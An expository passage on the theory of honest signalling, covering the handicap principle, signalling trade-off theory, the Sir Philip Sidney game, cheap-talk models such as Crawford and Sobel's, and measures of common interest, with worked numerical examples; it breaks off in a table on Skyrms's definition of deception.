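Hurd reached this conclusion in 1995, as did Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom in 2001. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, then proved it for a broad class of models. In these models a sender asks for an amount *z* of something the receiver controls, such as food. The sender's benefit is *B*(*z*), and the receiver would like to give this particular sender the amount *ẑ*. Let *T*(*z*) stand for everything else that asking for *z* adds to the sender's payoff or takes from it. Honesty is stable if

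*T*(*z*) = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …,

where *ε* is positive. When *z* equals *ẑ*, the slope of *B* + *T* is *B*′ − *B*′ = 0 and its second derivative is −2*ε*, so the sender's payoff peaks at exactly the amount the receiver wants to give. The term *D*, which is what an honest sender pays or receives at equilibrium, appears in neither calculation. It can be a loss, zero or a gain. Számadó and colleagues also found equilibria with free or beneficial signals in models like Grafen's, where fitness components multiply.

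A defender of Grafen has a partial answer. *D* is the same whatever the sender asks for, so changing it does not affect the added cost of asking for more. The slope of *T* at the honest request is −*B*′(*ẑ*), which is negative whenever the sender would like more than it gets. An honest sender could therefore always reduce its cost by asking for slightly less. Grafen was right that extra advertising must carry a cost in a model with a continuous range of signals, but wrong to infer that an honest signal must carry a net cost. This defense does not apply to the free leap, because the fast gazelle has only two options and gives up nothing by leaping.

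"Waste" is harder to defend. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports a different hypothesis, published by Zahavi in 1977, that males adjust their displays to their condition. The stronger male in the table is 70% fitter advertising at 3.69 than at 2, so he benefits from the larger display. He still wastes something, in a sense. If females could see quality directly, he could advertise at the minimum and have a fitness of 0.064 × 0.16 ≈ 0.0102, nearly five times his fitness at 3.69. He loses the difference because females cannot see his quality, and a bigger loss would not make them any better informed. If the worst male's quality had been 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same male would have had to advertise at 4.76, and females would still have rated him at 0.4.

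### Trade-offs in place of costs

Számadó and colleagues propose replacing both the handicap principle and the phrase "costly signaling" with signaling trade-off theory. A sender faces a trade-off when getting more of one thing, such as mates, means accepting less of another, such as survival. If senders of different quality face different trade-offs, each type does best with a different signal, so receivers can infer the type from the signal. If all senders face the same trade-off, they settle on the same signal and the weaker ones pass for the stronger. For example, an edible butterfly can copy a toxic species' warning pattern if the pattern involves the same trade-off for both.

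Differences in benefit, like differences in cost, can keep signals honest. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a model of begging, a needier animal gains more from the same gift.

Unlike the handicap principle, the theory predicts that dishonest signals should be as costly as honest ones, because cost is not what keeps signals honest. A bird that feigns a broken wing, for example, puts itself in danger by drawing a predator toward it, even though its wing is fine. The theory also predicts more deception when a sender's circumstances remove the trade-off that kept it honest. A male that will soon die anyway may do best to put everything into display, because he has little chance of survival to protect. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) mentions two apparent cases, that male fruit flies court more when they have parasites and that male sticklebacks show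 brighter colors when they are short of food. Many studies, though not all, find such last efforts.

Fromhage and Henshaw offer a separate reason to expect honest displays. They give each male a budget of resources to divide between mating success and survival, and they multiply the two to get his fitness. The more he has of one, the more he gains by increasing the other. A male with a larger budget therefore usually spends more on both, and his display reveals his budget. The argument does not require a given ornament to use more resources in a weak male. An extra eyespot can use the same amount in every peacock and still take a larger share of a small budget.

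In one of their examples, *u* units spent on display yield a mating success of 1.5*u* − 0.7*u*², and survival equals the number of units left. If fitness were the sum of the two, males with budgets of 1 and 2 would both spend 0.36 on display, and females could not tell from the display which male had more. If fitness is the product, they spend 0.43 and 0.69. Honesty can fail if each extra unit spent on survival improves it more than the last, because the richest males may then neglect display to live longer.

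This model supports the view that honesty depends on the cost of cheating, and Fromhage and Henshaw say explicitly that costly dishonesty is enough to keep signals honest. The model isn't evidence that honest signals can be free, because display in it always uses resources that could have gone into survival. It also leaves out the evolution of female preferences.

Field evidence against handicaps is less decisive than critics suggest. Számadó and colleagues cite studies finding that the peacock's train did not hinder movement and that males with longer trains even took off faster. But Grafen warned in 1990 that comparing males this way would hide the cost, because better males have both larger displays and greater vigor. Similarly, families with expensive houses often have expensive cars too, although every family has to choose how to divide its money. To measure the trade-off, a researcher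 would have to alter the trains of strong and weak males and record the changes in survival and mating.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Many biologists who write about "costly signaling" already mean the cost of cheating. Számadó and colleagues quote a 2014 paper by Biernaskie and colleagues that describes the potential cost of faking as the fundamental aspect of the theory, and extends the theory to signals that cost honest senders almost nothing. They present this as an example of the confusion, but it reads more like agreement. Grafen also used "costly" broadly. In an earlier model by the biologist Magnus Enquist, animals announce their strength with signals that are free to make, and a weak animal that claims to be strong risks a fight with a strong one. Grafen counted those signals as costly because of how opponents respond to them.

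Penn and Számadó deny that the disagreement is only verbal, and they have a point. Someone who thinks a costly display proves quality will measure how much energy it uses, while someone who thinks cheating has to be unprofitable will measure what a weak sender would gain and lose by copying a strong one. Energy use can be high for a dishonest signal and low for an honest one.

Trade-off theory, however, may define trade-offs too broadly. Számadó and colleagues predict trade-offs in every honest communication system, and they count punishment by rivals and the physical limits of a stag's throat as cases or consequences of trade-offs. If any reason lying doesn't benefit the signaler counts as a trade-off, the theory comes close to restating the definition of an equilibrium. The theory is more informative when researchers specify the trade-off in advance and then change it.

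### The same signals with different payoffs

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, did this with 196 students in Budapest. A computer randomly made each sender high or low quality. The sender chose a high or low signal, and a receiver then decided whether to give the sender a resource worth 1,200 Hungarian forints. Every sender wanted the resource, but receivers earned money by giving it only to high-quality senders. The table describes five of the nine payoff schemes used.

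| High-quality sender's payment for the high signal | Extra cost of choosing high over low: high-quality sender | Extra cost of choosing high over low: low-quality sender | Handicap principle predicts | Trade-off theory predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receives 100 | 200 | 1,500 | Dishonest | Honest |
| 0 | 200 | 1,500 | Dishonest | Honest |
| Pays 100 | 200 | 1,500 | Honest | Honest |
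| Pays 100 | 0 | 0 | Honest | Dishonest |
| Pays 100 | 1,500 | 1,500 | Honest | Dishonest |

In the first three schemes, a high-quality sender who wins the resource with the high signal gains a net 1,000, while a low-quality sender who does the same loses 300. Changing these net payoffs affected the reliability of the signals much more than changing what honest senders paid. Honesty was very high even when high-quality senders received money for sending the high signal.

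That last result is a little less striking than it sounds. High-quality senders who received 100 for the high signal would have received 300 for the low one, so they still gave up 200 by being honest. The three schemes in which they paid 100 are better evidence against the handicap principle, because signals became reliable only where cheating cost low-quality senders more than they could gain from it. The experiment cannot show which payoffs animals face in the wild.

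It bears directly on the support claim, because the students had the same two signals in every scheme and only the payoffs changed. A different medium would have helped them only by changing those payoffs.

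## Signalling between relatives: the Sir Philip Sidney game

The students in Budapest had no stake in each other's earnings, so only the payoffs attached to their signals could keep them honest. Relatives do have a stake in each other's success. When a chick begs for food it doesn't need, its parent has less food for raising the chick's siblings, which share many of the chick's genes. In 1991 John Maynard Smith devised a game that combines this stake with the cost of a signal.

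The game is named after Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century English statesman who, lying wounded at Zutphen, gave his water to another soldier with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". In the game, a donor holds a single resource, such as a flask of water or a piece of food. The sender, a relative of the donor, is either needy or healthy, and only the sender knows which. The sender signals or stays silent, and the donor then hands over the resource or keeps it.

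### The conditions for honesty

Whoever consumes the resource has a fitness of 1. The donor loses *d* by giving it away. A sender that doesn't get it loses *a* if needy and *b* if healthy, where *a* is larger than *b*. The sender is needy with probability *m*. Signalling reduces the sender's fitness by *c* whether or not the donor responds. Selection favors inclusive fitness, which is an individual's own fitness plus *k* times its relative's, where *k* is their relatedness (0.5 for a parent and child).

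Suppose the donor gives only in response to a signal. A needy sender that signals has an inclusive fitness of 1 − *c* + *k*(1 − *d*). If it stays silent, it has 1 − *a* + *k*. Signaling is better if *a* > *c* + *kd*. For a healthy sender the same comparison has *b* in place of *a*, and silence is better if *c* + *kd* > *b*. The sender is therefore honest if

*a* > *c* + *kd* > *b*.

The donor gives up *d* and gains *k* times whatever loss it spares its relative. Giving to a needy sender pays if *ka* > *d*, and refusing a healthy one pays if *d* > *kb*. Together these give

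*a* > *d*/*k* > *b*.

The term *kd* is what a liar loses through the harm to its relative. A healthy sender that lies successfully gains *b* − *kd* before paying for the signal, so the cheapest believable signal costs

*c* = *b* − *kd*.

At exactly this cost a healthy sender has nothing to gain by lying, and any higher cost is wasted.

### Honest and worse off

Let *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3, *d* = 0.2, *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.5. The donor wants to give only to a needy sender, because *d*/*k* = 0.4 lies between *b* and *a*. The signal must cost *b* − *kd* = 0.2. Honest signaling then gives the sender an average inclusive fitness of 1.2 and the donor 1.275. If the sender never signals and the donor always gives, the sender gets 1.4 and the donor 1.3.

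Both the donor and the sender do better without communication. With honest signals, the donor can avoid giving to healthy senders. Each refusal gains the donor *d* − *kb* = 0.05, and half the senders are healthy, so the average gain is 0.025. But the other half each lose 0.2 by signalling, and because the donor is related to them, its share of that loss averages 0.05 across all senders.

The always-give arrangement is also stable. A donor that knows nothing about the sender's state expects giving to spare its relative a loss of 0.55, which is worth 0.275 to the donor, while giving costs it only 0.2. Bergstrom and Lachmann discovered this problem in 1997 in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* They point out that the cost of the signal depends only on how much a healthy sender would gain by lying, while the value of the information also depends on how common each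 state is. In the table, only the chance of need varies.

| Chance of need | Donor's best policy without signals | Sender and donor without signals | Sender and donor with honest signals | Who gains from honest signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Never give | 1.15 and 1.325 | 1.20 and 1.335 | Both |
| 0.25 | Always give | 1.40 and 1.300 | 1.20 and 1.3125 | Donor only |
| 0.50 | Always give | 1.40 and 1.300 | 1.20 and 1.275 | Neither |

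In the first row, need is rare, so a donor without information never gives, and honest signals rescue the few senders that need help. This is an exception to Quanta Magazine's claim that honesty is stable only when its cost leaves both parties worse off than if the signal had never evolved.

The problem extends well beyond this example. In a 1992 version of the game by Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen, both players' fitness without the resource can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender can choose a signal of any strength. Bergstrom and Lachmann compared fully honest signaling in this version with guesswork, in which the donor considers only its own condition and gives if it can spare the resource. Both players do better with guesswork whenever *k* is below √(2/3), or about 0.82, a range that includes every parent and child.

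These results assume that a signal has the same cost for needy and healthy senders. If begging had no cost for a needy chick and a cost of 0.2 for a healthy one, honesty would be just as stable. In the example with *m* = 0.5, the sender would then get 1.3 and the donor 1.325. The donor would gain from communication, but the sender would still prefer a donor that always gave. *One problem, too many solutions* proves that a related model of begging, in which a signal's cost depends on the chick's condition, has infinitely many honest equilibria. In some of them, certain chicks benefit from signaling itself.

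### Free messages

If *b* is 0.08 and the other numbers stay the same, a healthy sender that lies gains 0.08 but loses *kd* = 0.1 through its relative, so it stays silent even if the signal is free. Honest signaling gives the sender 1.41 and the donor 1.38, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 if the donor always gave. The two therefore agree about when the donor should give. Maynard Smith described such a case in a recording for Web of Stories, an archive of scientists' reminiscences. He said that whenever Sidney would benefit from handing over the water, the soldier would benefit from asking for it, so they have no conflict of interest.

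Free messages can also be honest when the players agree only some of the time. Bergstrom and Lachmann show in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* that this is possible under very general conditions, and that free messages can leave both players better off than either costly signals or silence.

Signalling can stay honest if the messages are less precise. In the version where fitness varies continuously, nearly every sender would exaggerate its need if donors believed exact reports. If there are only two messages, "I need it" and "I'm fine", a sender can no longer exaggerate slightly. A sender in nearly perfect condition would gain so little from the resource that the harm to its relative would outweigh the gain.

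The dividing line can be worked out if every level of fitness is equally likely. A donor whose own fitness without the resource is *y* gives it away if *y* > 1 − *k*(1 − *w*), where *w* is the average fitness of senders that use the message it heard. Let *t* be the fitness at which a sender is indifferent between the messages. Senders that say "I need it" then have an average fitness of *t*/2, and those that say "I'm fine" have an average of (1 + *t*)/2. The choice of message matters only if the donor's fitness lies between the two corresponding thresholds, and such donors lose *k*(3 − 2*t*)/4 on average by giving. The sender on the line gains 1 − *t* from the resource and counts the donor's loss at a weight of *k*, so

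1 − *t* = *k*²(3 − 2*t*)/4, which gives *t* = (4 − 3*k*²)/(4 − 2*k*²).

For a parent and child, *t* is about 0.93. The table gives both players' inclusive fitness in that case.

| Arrangement, with *k* = 0.5 | Sender | Donor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The donor never gives | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| Costly, fully honest signals | 1.083 | 1.260 |
| No signals, and the donor guesses | 1.109 | 1.281 |
| Two free messages | 1.117 | 1.283 |

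Both players do best with the free messages, but the advantage is small because 93% of senders send the same one. If the players were clones, *t* would be 0.5 and the messages would split the senders evenly. For half-siblings *t* is 0.98, and for strangers it is 1, so every sender says "I need it" and the donor learns nothing. This comparison is a suitable test of the support claim because the messages stop carrying information when the shared interest disappears, even though the channel stays the same.

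Several types of sender can also share a signal that reduces the sender's fitness. *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel* (Lachmann and Bergstrom, 1998) describes senders that may be desperate, needy or healthy. All three types can share a signal, each can have its own, or the needy can share one with either of the other types. The desperate and the healthy can't share a signal that the needy avoid. If a healthy sender benefits enough from a better chance of the resource to justify the signal, a needy sender benefits more and would send it too.

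This grouping can avoid large losses when one type is rare. In the example with two types, needy senders must give up 0.2 to distinguish themselves from healthy ones, even if only one sender in a hundred is healthy. The donor loses much less by letting the rare healthy sender pass as needy. The donor can therefore be better off tolerating some deception than preventing it.

### Partly honest signals

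*Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) offers another explanation for honesty at low cost, the hybrid equilibrium. In this game, the equilibrium requires a signal cost above zero but below *b* − *kd*, and a donor that would keep the resource if it had no information.

With the original numbers, such a donor keeps the resource only if *m* is below 0.2. If *m* is 0.1 and the signal costs 0.05, a quarter of what full honesty requires, both sides vary their behavior, as in the hybrid equilibrium between gazelles and cheetahs. Donors respond to a quarter of signals, all needy senders and four in nine healthy ones signal, and neither side can gain by changing its behavior. A healthy sender breaks even because a one-in-four chance of gaining 0.2 is worth the 0.05 it loses by signalling. Half of all senders signal, and one in five of those is needy. By responding,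 a donor therefore spares its relative an average loss of 0.4, which is worth 0.2 to the donor, the same amount it gives up.

A signal raises the probability that the sender is in need from 10% to 20%. The donor only breaks even on its gifts, and the cost of its relatives' signals lowers its payoff to 1.3125, from 1.325 without signals. The sender's average payoff rises from 1.15 to 1.1625. In any hybrid equilibrium of this kind, the donor gets what it would get by never giving, minus its share of the cost of the signals. Low-cost signals therefore reduce the problem of excessive cost but don't remove it for the donor. Fully honest signals at a cost of 0.2 would be better for both players here, so the case for the hybrid depends on whether evolution is more likely to reach it.

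### What evolves and what players learn

In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman describe using replicator dynamics to study whether honest signaling would evolve. In these equations, a strategy becomes more common when it does better than the population average. Fully honest signaling is stable, but a population has to start near it to get there. When relatives' interests conflicted, populations were more likely to end up with no communication, known as pooling, and sometimes fewer than 20% of random starting points led to honest signaling. Pooling remained a problem even for clones, whose interests are identical, especially when need was very common or very rare.

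Kane and Zollman extended this to 1,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs that allow honest signaling, with 1,000 starting populations for each. In almost half the sets, very few starting populations evolved to signal honestly. They then gave senders two signals, one costly enough to sustain full honesty and one not. For the vast majority of payoffs, the hybrid equilibrium with the low-cost signal evolved more often than honest signaling with the high-cost one. Honest signaling evolved more often only when the high-cost signal was barely costly enough to deter liars and the low-cost one had almost no cost.

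Kane and Zollman's results are good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about animals. They drew the payoffs uniformly at random, and payoffs in nature may not be distributed that way. They also left out mutation, chance, and senders with different costs for the same signal. They cite several studies that found animal displays to have low costs and at least one that found a high cost, so the field evidence is mixed. Data from a hybrid population can also look like noisy data from an honest one. They suggest distinguishing the two by looking for variation among parents as well as among chicks, because a hybrid equilibrium needs some parents that ignore begging.

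The same pattern appears in signalling between non-relatives. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found that populations playing Spence's education game also seldom reach the equilibrium in which diplomas sort applicants perfectly, and that partly informative mixtures matter more. Huttegger and Zollman describe another of Wagner's models, in which sender and receiver never agree about the best act. There is no communication at that game's equilibrium, but the population never settles down, and some information passes for a while before the code collapses.

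Other researchers have looked for outcomes with fewer theoretical assumptions. *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling* applied genetic algorithms, which breed the better-scoring strategies, to a version of the game that biologists often cite as a model of mostly honest signalling with a few cheats. The algorithms found another solution, in which senders never signal and donors always give.

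In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had two programs, a sender and a donor, learn the game by trial and error over 500 rounds. They ran this 1,000 times for each of three sets of payoffs. Senders most often learned never to signal, in 46% to 83% of runs. Donors learned to keep the resource under one set of payoffs (97% of runs) and to give it away whether or not the sender signaled under the other two (95% and 48%). Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signaling.

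Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because the donor could learn nothing useful from a signal. In each run, the sender was thirsty either in every round or in none. More importantly, none of the three sets of payoffs satisfies *a* > *d*/*k* > *b*. In the first, the donor loses 0.8 by giving, while saving a thirsty relative is worth only 0.5 to it, so it should always refuse. In the others, it loses 0.1 or 0.05, and giving to a relative that isn't thirsty is still worth 0.72 or 0.225 to it, so it should always give. They argue for the general claim by comparing signaling with silence while holding the donor's response fixed, but a sender signals in order to change that response. As in Noble's simulations, the programs learned not to send a signal that lowered their payoff when the receiver would act the same way without it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also cite an experiment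 with blue jays in which honesty persisted when senders lost a lot by signaling and disappeared when they lost little. That result is hard to reconcile with the expectation that signals stay partly honest when the loss is small.

People did better than the jays in an experiment by Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (2015; journal version *Communication without common interest*, 2020). Participants played a signaling game in which the signal cost too little to align the interests of sender and receiver. They learned a partly informative code, as the theory predicts. Számadó and colleagues note that the experiment compared this game only with one in which the players' interests coincided, so it doesn't identify which feature of the payoffs kept the signals partly honest.

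The journal title is also a little too strong. A hybrid equilibrium requires a receiver that wants to respond to some of the senders, so the players' interests must partly overlap, and the signals in the experiment were costly. The experiment counts against the silence claim, because people informed each other despite a conflict over how the receiver should respond. It would count against the support claim only if the messages had stayed informative without the cost and the overlap.

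## How much a wider channel adds when interests differ

Relatives could communicate honestly through free messages when they had only two to choose from, because a sender then could not exaggerate slightly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, had already found a similar pattern between parties with no stake in each other's welfare. Their model makes it possible to calculate how much a larger vocabulary helps.

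### One report about one number

Suppose a field officer for an aid agency knows how much money a flooded town needs. The need, *θ*, in millions of dollars, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The officer sends a free message, and the agency then sends the town an amount *a*. The agency's loss is (*a* − *θ*)², so it wants to send exactly what the town needs. The officer's loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², so the officer always wants the town to get *b* more than it needs.

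Exact reports can't stay honest, because if the agency believed every figure, the officer would add *b* to each one. If the agency then subtracted *b*, the officer would add 2*b*, and so on.

Rougher reports can. Between any two amounts that the agency might send, the officer prefers whichever is closer to *θ* + *b*. The officer therefore prefers the lower amount when the need is below some point *t* and the higher amount when it is above *t*, where *t* + *b* is halfway between the two amounts. This means that messages can only sort needs into intervals. The agency sends the average need behind each message, so the lower amount is at most *t*, which puts it at least *b* below the midpoint. The two amounts must therefore be at least 2*b* apart, and only a limited number of such amounts fit between 0 and 1.

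Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of lecture notes on cheap talk, derives the positions of the cuts. The agency sends the midpoint of whichever interval the officer reports. At a cut *θ*<sub>*n*</sub> the officer must be indifferent between the intervals on either side, which requires

*θ*<sub>*n*+1</sub> − *θ*<sub>*n*</sub> = (*θ*<sub>*n*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*n*−1</sub>) + 4*b*.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the first has length *x*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* is positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

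1 > 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*.

When *b* is 0.05, the right side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The cuts are near 0.13 and 0.47, and the agency sends about $67,000, $300,000 or $733,000. An officer whose town needs $133,000 wants it to get $183,000, which is halfway between the two smaller grants. Reports of low need are more precise than reports of high need because the officer is never tempted to understate.

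The table shows what a larger vocabulary adds. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

| Different messages available | Bits conveyed, *b* = 0 | Agency's average loss, *b* = 0 | Bits conveyed, *b* = 0.05 | Agency's average loss, *b* = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.0208 | 0.97 | 0.0233 |
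| 3 | 1.58 | 0.0093 | 1.40 | 0.0159 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.0052 | 1.40 | 0.0159 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | less than 0.0000001 | 1.40 | 0.0159 |

A second message helps the biased officer's agency almost as much as it helps the other agency. A fourth adds nothing for the biased officer's agency, because even if the officer used all thousand words, they would fall into three groups of synonyms. When *b* is 0.25, even two intervals would require 1 > 1, so the officer can convey nothing.

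These figures are maximums. There is always an equilibrium in which the agency ignores the officer, and whenever a three-interval equilibrium exists, a two-interval one does too. The agency does better with three intervals, and so does the officer, whose average loss is always the agency's plus *b*². In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, and the theorem still holds. The agency could avoid most of its loss by letting the officer decide, which would leave it with a loss of only *b*², or 0.0025.

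### When decoding more yields less

The agency in this model does whatever seems best once it has heard the message. Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, instead study a receiver that announces and commits to how it will interpret each message before the sender chooses what to send.

One of their examples can be recast as a garage telling an insurer whether a car's damage is light, moderate or severe. The table gives the garage's payoffs.

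| True damage | Insurer concludes "light" | Insurer concludes "moderate" | Insurer concludes "severe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Moderate | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the insurer believes every report, the garage reports light damage as moderate, and it loses nothing by reporting moderate damage as severe. The insurer can therefore count on identifying only severe damage correctly. Suppose it instead announces that it will treat "moderate" as "severe". The garage can then no longer gain by reporting light damage as moderate. Its payoff for a lightly damaged car is 0 if it tells the truth and −1 if the insurer treats the damage as severe, so it tells the truth. The insurer always gets moderate damage wrong, but it always identifies light and severe damage correctly.

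Vora and Kulkarni generalize this by linking two states whenever the sender would lose nothing by passing one off as the other. The receiver can be sure of recovering a set of states only if no two are linked. They then let the sender report on a string of *n* states at once, with its payoff averaged over the string. The number of strings the receiver can recover without error grows roughly as *S*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *S* depends only on the sender's preferences. They call *S* the sender's information extraction capacity.

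A noisy channel imposes a separate limit. Its zero-error capacity, *Z*, is the corresponding growth rate for strings that noise can never confuse with one another. Their theorem is that a receiver who commits to the best decoding rule recovers information at the rate

min(*S*, *Z*).

For the garage, the bounds give *S* = 2, compared with 3 for an honest sender. A better channel helps the insurer until it can reliably carry two different symbols per car, and further improvement adds nothing.

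The size of the sender's gains and losses matters as well as their direction. In another of their examples there are three levels, and the sender gains 1 by understating a level and loses 4 by overstating one. From a single report, the receiver can be sure of only one level. Over long strings of reports, *S* is 3, the highest value possible. The receiver achieves this by accepting only strings in which each level appears equally often, so that an understatement in one place forces an overstatement elsewhere. The sender always loses more than it gains by rearranging the true levels. With six reports, there are 90 acceptable strings. With thirty, there are about 5.6 trillion, as many as if the receiver could freely distinguish 2.66 levels per report.

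### Linking many decisions

The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein published a general version of this idea in 2007. According to Vora and Kulkarni, the mechanism links many independent copies of one decision, and the obstacles to honest reporting shrink as the number of copies grows. This happens because each person must make each claim about as often as it is likely to be true, so they can't exaggerate every time.

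The field officer's case shows why this works. If the officer reports on *n* towns, the officer's total loss is

Σ(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*)² = Σ(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>)² − 2*b*Σ(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *nb*².

If the agency's total spending is fixed, the officer's reports can reduce the first term, which is the agency's own loss, but can't change the last two.

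Suppose the officer ranks the *n* towns by need, and the agency sends the town in place *k* from the bottom its expected need, *k*/(*n* + 1). The officer does best to rank them truthfully, whatever the value of *b*, and the agency's average loss per town is 1/(6(*n* + 1)). At *b* = 0.25, an officer reporting on one town alone could convey nothing, and the loss would be 0.083. Ranking nine towns reduces the loss per town to 0.017, and ranking 99 reduces it to 0.0017. The messages are still free and impossible to check. The agency doesn't need to commit to these amounts in advance, because it would choose them anyway after hearing the ranking.

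A wider channel does add information here. Nine towns have 362,880 possible rankings, which take about 18 bits to distinguish. The officer uses that capacity honestly because both parties agree about which towns need more. An officer who wanted extra money only for a home town would rank that town too high. The result fits the support claim, but also shows that studying one decision at a time can badly underestimate how much two parties have in common.

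Wolitzky describes a similar case from work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. A seller has two goods of unknown value and wants to sell either one. The buyer would never believe "this is excellent", but can believe "this one is the better of the two", because the seller is equally happy to sell either. In their example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer.

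### Noise, conversation and mediators

Random errors in a channel can increase the information it conveys. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds such errors to Crawford and Sobel's model. When *b* is 0.1 and messages always arrive intact, the officer can report only whether the need is above 0.3, and the agency's average loss is 37/1200. If a random message replaces one in every 126, and the agency can't tell which, the officer can sort needs into three intervals, with cuts at 0.04 and 0.32. The agency's average loss then falls to 36/1200, and the information conveyed rises from 0.88 bits to about 1.04.

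The officer reserves one word for the middle interval and one for the top, and picks at random from all the other words when the need is below 0.04. A garbled message then almost always looks like a report of very low need. The agency allows for this by sending 0.10 instead of 0.02 in response to such reports. This makes admitting a low need more attractive to the officer, who wants the town to get more than it needs.

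A little noise helps at almost every value of *b* below 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it makes some communication possible where ordinary talk about one town conveys nothing. Blume and colleagues credit the first example to the economist Roger Myerson, who imagined a sender with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two states, so when no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent.

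Longer conversations can have the same effect without noise. Wolitzky explains a method that Vijay Krishna and John Morgan devised. When *b* is 0.1, the officer first says whether the need is above 0.2. If it is, the officer and the agency hold a lottery by simultaneously naming random numbers and adding them, so neither can rig the result. With probability 5/9, the officer then says whether the need is above 0.4. Otherwise the conversation ends. Officers with low needs admit them immediately, because if they claimed a higher need and the conversation ended there, the agency would send far more than they want. The agency's loss is again 36/1200.

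Extra rounds of talk therefore helped both parties, although nobody's preferences changed. The improvement is small, about 3%, but it is the most that talk can achieve in this case. According to Wolitzky, Maria Goltsman and colleagues proved that when *b* is below 1/8, even a trusted mediator who relays messages can't improve on Krishna and Morgan's method.

### Measuring common interest

A single number, *b*, can describe the conflict between the officer and the agency because needs and grants both lie on a line. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) introduces a measure for games without that structure. Its games have three equally likely states, three free signals and three acts. The measure, *C*, is the share of pairs of acts that sender and receiver rank the same way, averaged over the states. It is 1 if their rankings match in every state and 0 if they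 are reversed in every state.

They generated 1,500 games with random payoffs at each level of *C* and had a computer search for equilibria in which the receiver's acts varied with the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with *C*. It didn't reach 100% even at *C* = 1, because sometimes one act is best in every state and the sender has nothing useful to report.

A few games had informative equilibria at *C* = 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez give this simplified example, with the sender's payoff first.

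| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender signals "red" in state 1, "blue" in state 3, and either one with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to "red" with act 1, and to "blue" with act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3. The receiver would prefer act 3 in state 1, but the sender sometimes sends "red" in state 2, where act 3 would earn the receiver nothing. The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

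Neither party benefits from this information. The sender averages 3 and the receiver 3.33, the same as if the receiver ignored the signals and always chose act 1. The equilibrium is fragile because the receiver could stop listening without losing anything. But in another of their examples, which meets a stricter test of conflict, both parties gain slightly. The receiver's average rises from 5 to 5.05, and the sender's rises from at most 3.33 to 3.48.

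So talk can be useful even when the two parties' rankings are reversed, but it is always useless in a constant-sum game, where one party's gain is the other's equal loss. The receiver can ignore the messages, and the sender can choose them at random regardless of the state, so neither can end up worse off than in silence. Since any gain for one would be a loss for the other, neither can end up better off either. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez don't claim to have found informative equilibria in constant-sum games.

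These examples refute the support claim if "shared interests" means only agreement about rankings. The claim could still be true if the term also covers how much each outcome matters, since in state 1 of the table both parties find act 1 nearly as good as their favorite act. Researchers can test this looser reading by changing the size of the payoffs without changing the rankings.

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, examined whether such communication would evolve. They started each random game from 1,000 different populations, and communication evolved more often as *C* rose. At *C* = 0 it persisted in a small share of runs, typically as cycles in which senders and receivers took turns exploiting each other. None of those runs settled into an informative equilibrium, and communication at *C* = 0 disappeared when they added mutation.

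### Deception or a shared code

The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a signal deceptive if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate in some respect and the sender benefits. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that this definition counts some fair arrangements as deceptive. In Skyrms's example, three states are equally likely. In the first two, the sender prefers a safe act that gives the sender a payoff of 10 and the receiver 8. An act suited to the exact state would give the receiver 10 but the sender only 2, and an act suited to the wrong one of the two states would give both nothing. In the third state, both prefer the same act, which gives each 10.

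The sender can use one signal for the first two states, so that the receiver picks the safe act. Skyrms counts this signal as deceptive, because in state 1 it raises the probability of state 2 from a third to a half. The table gives average payoffs.

| Arrangement | Sender | Receiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No signals | 4.00 | 6.67 |
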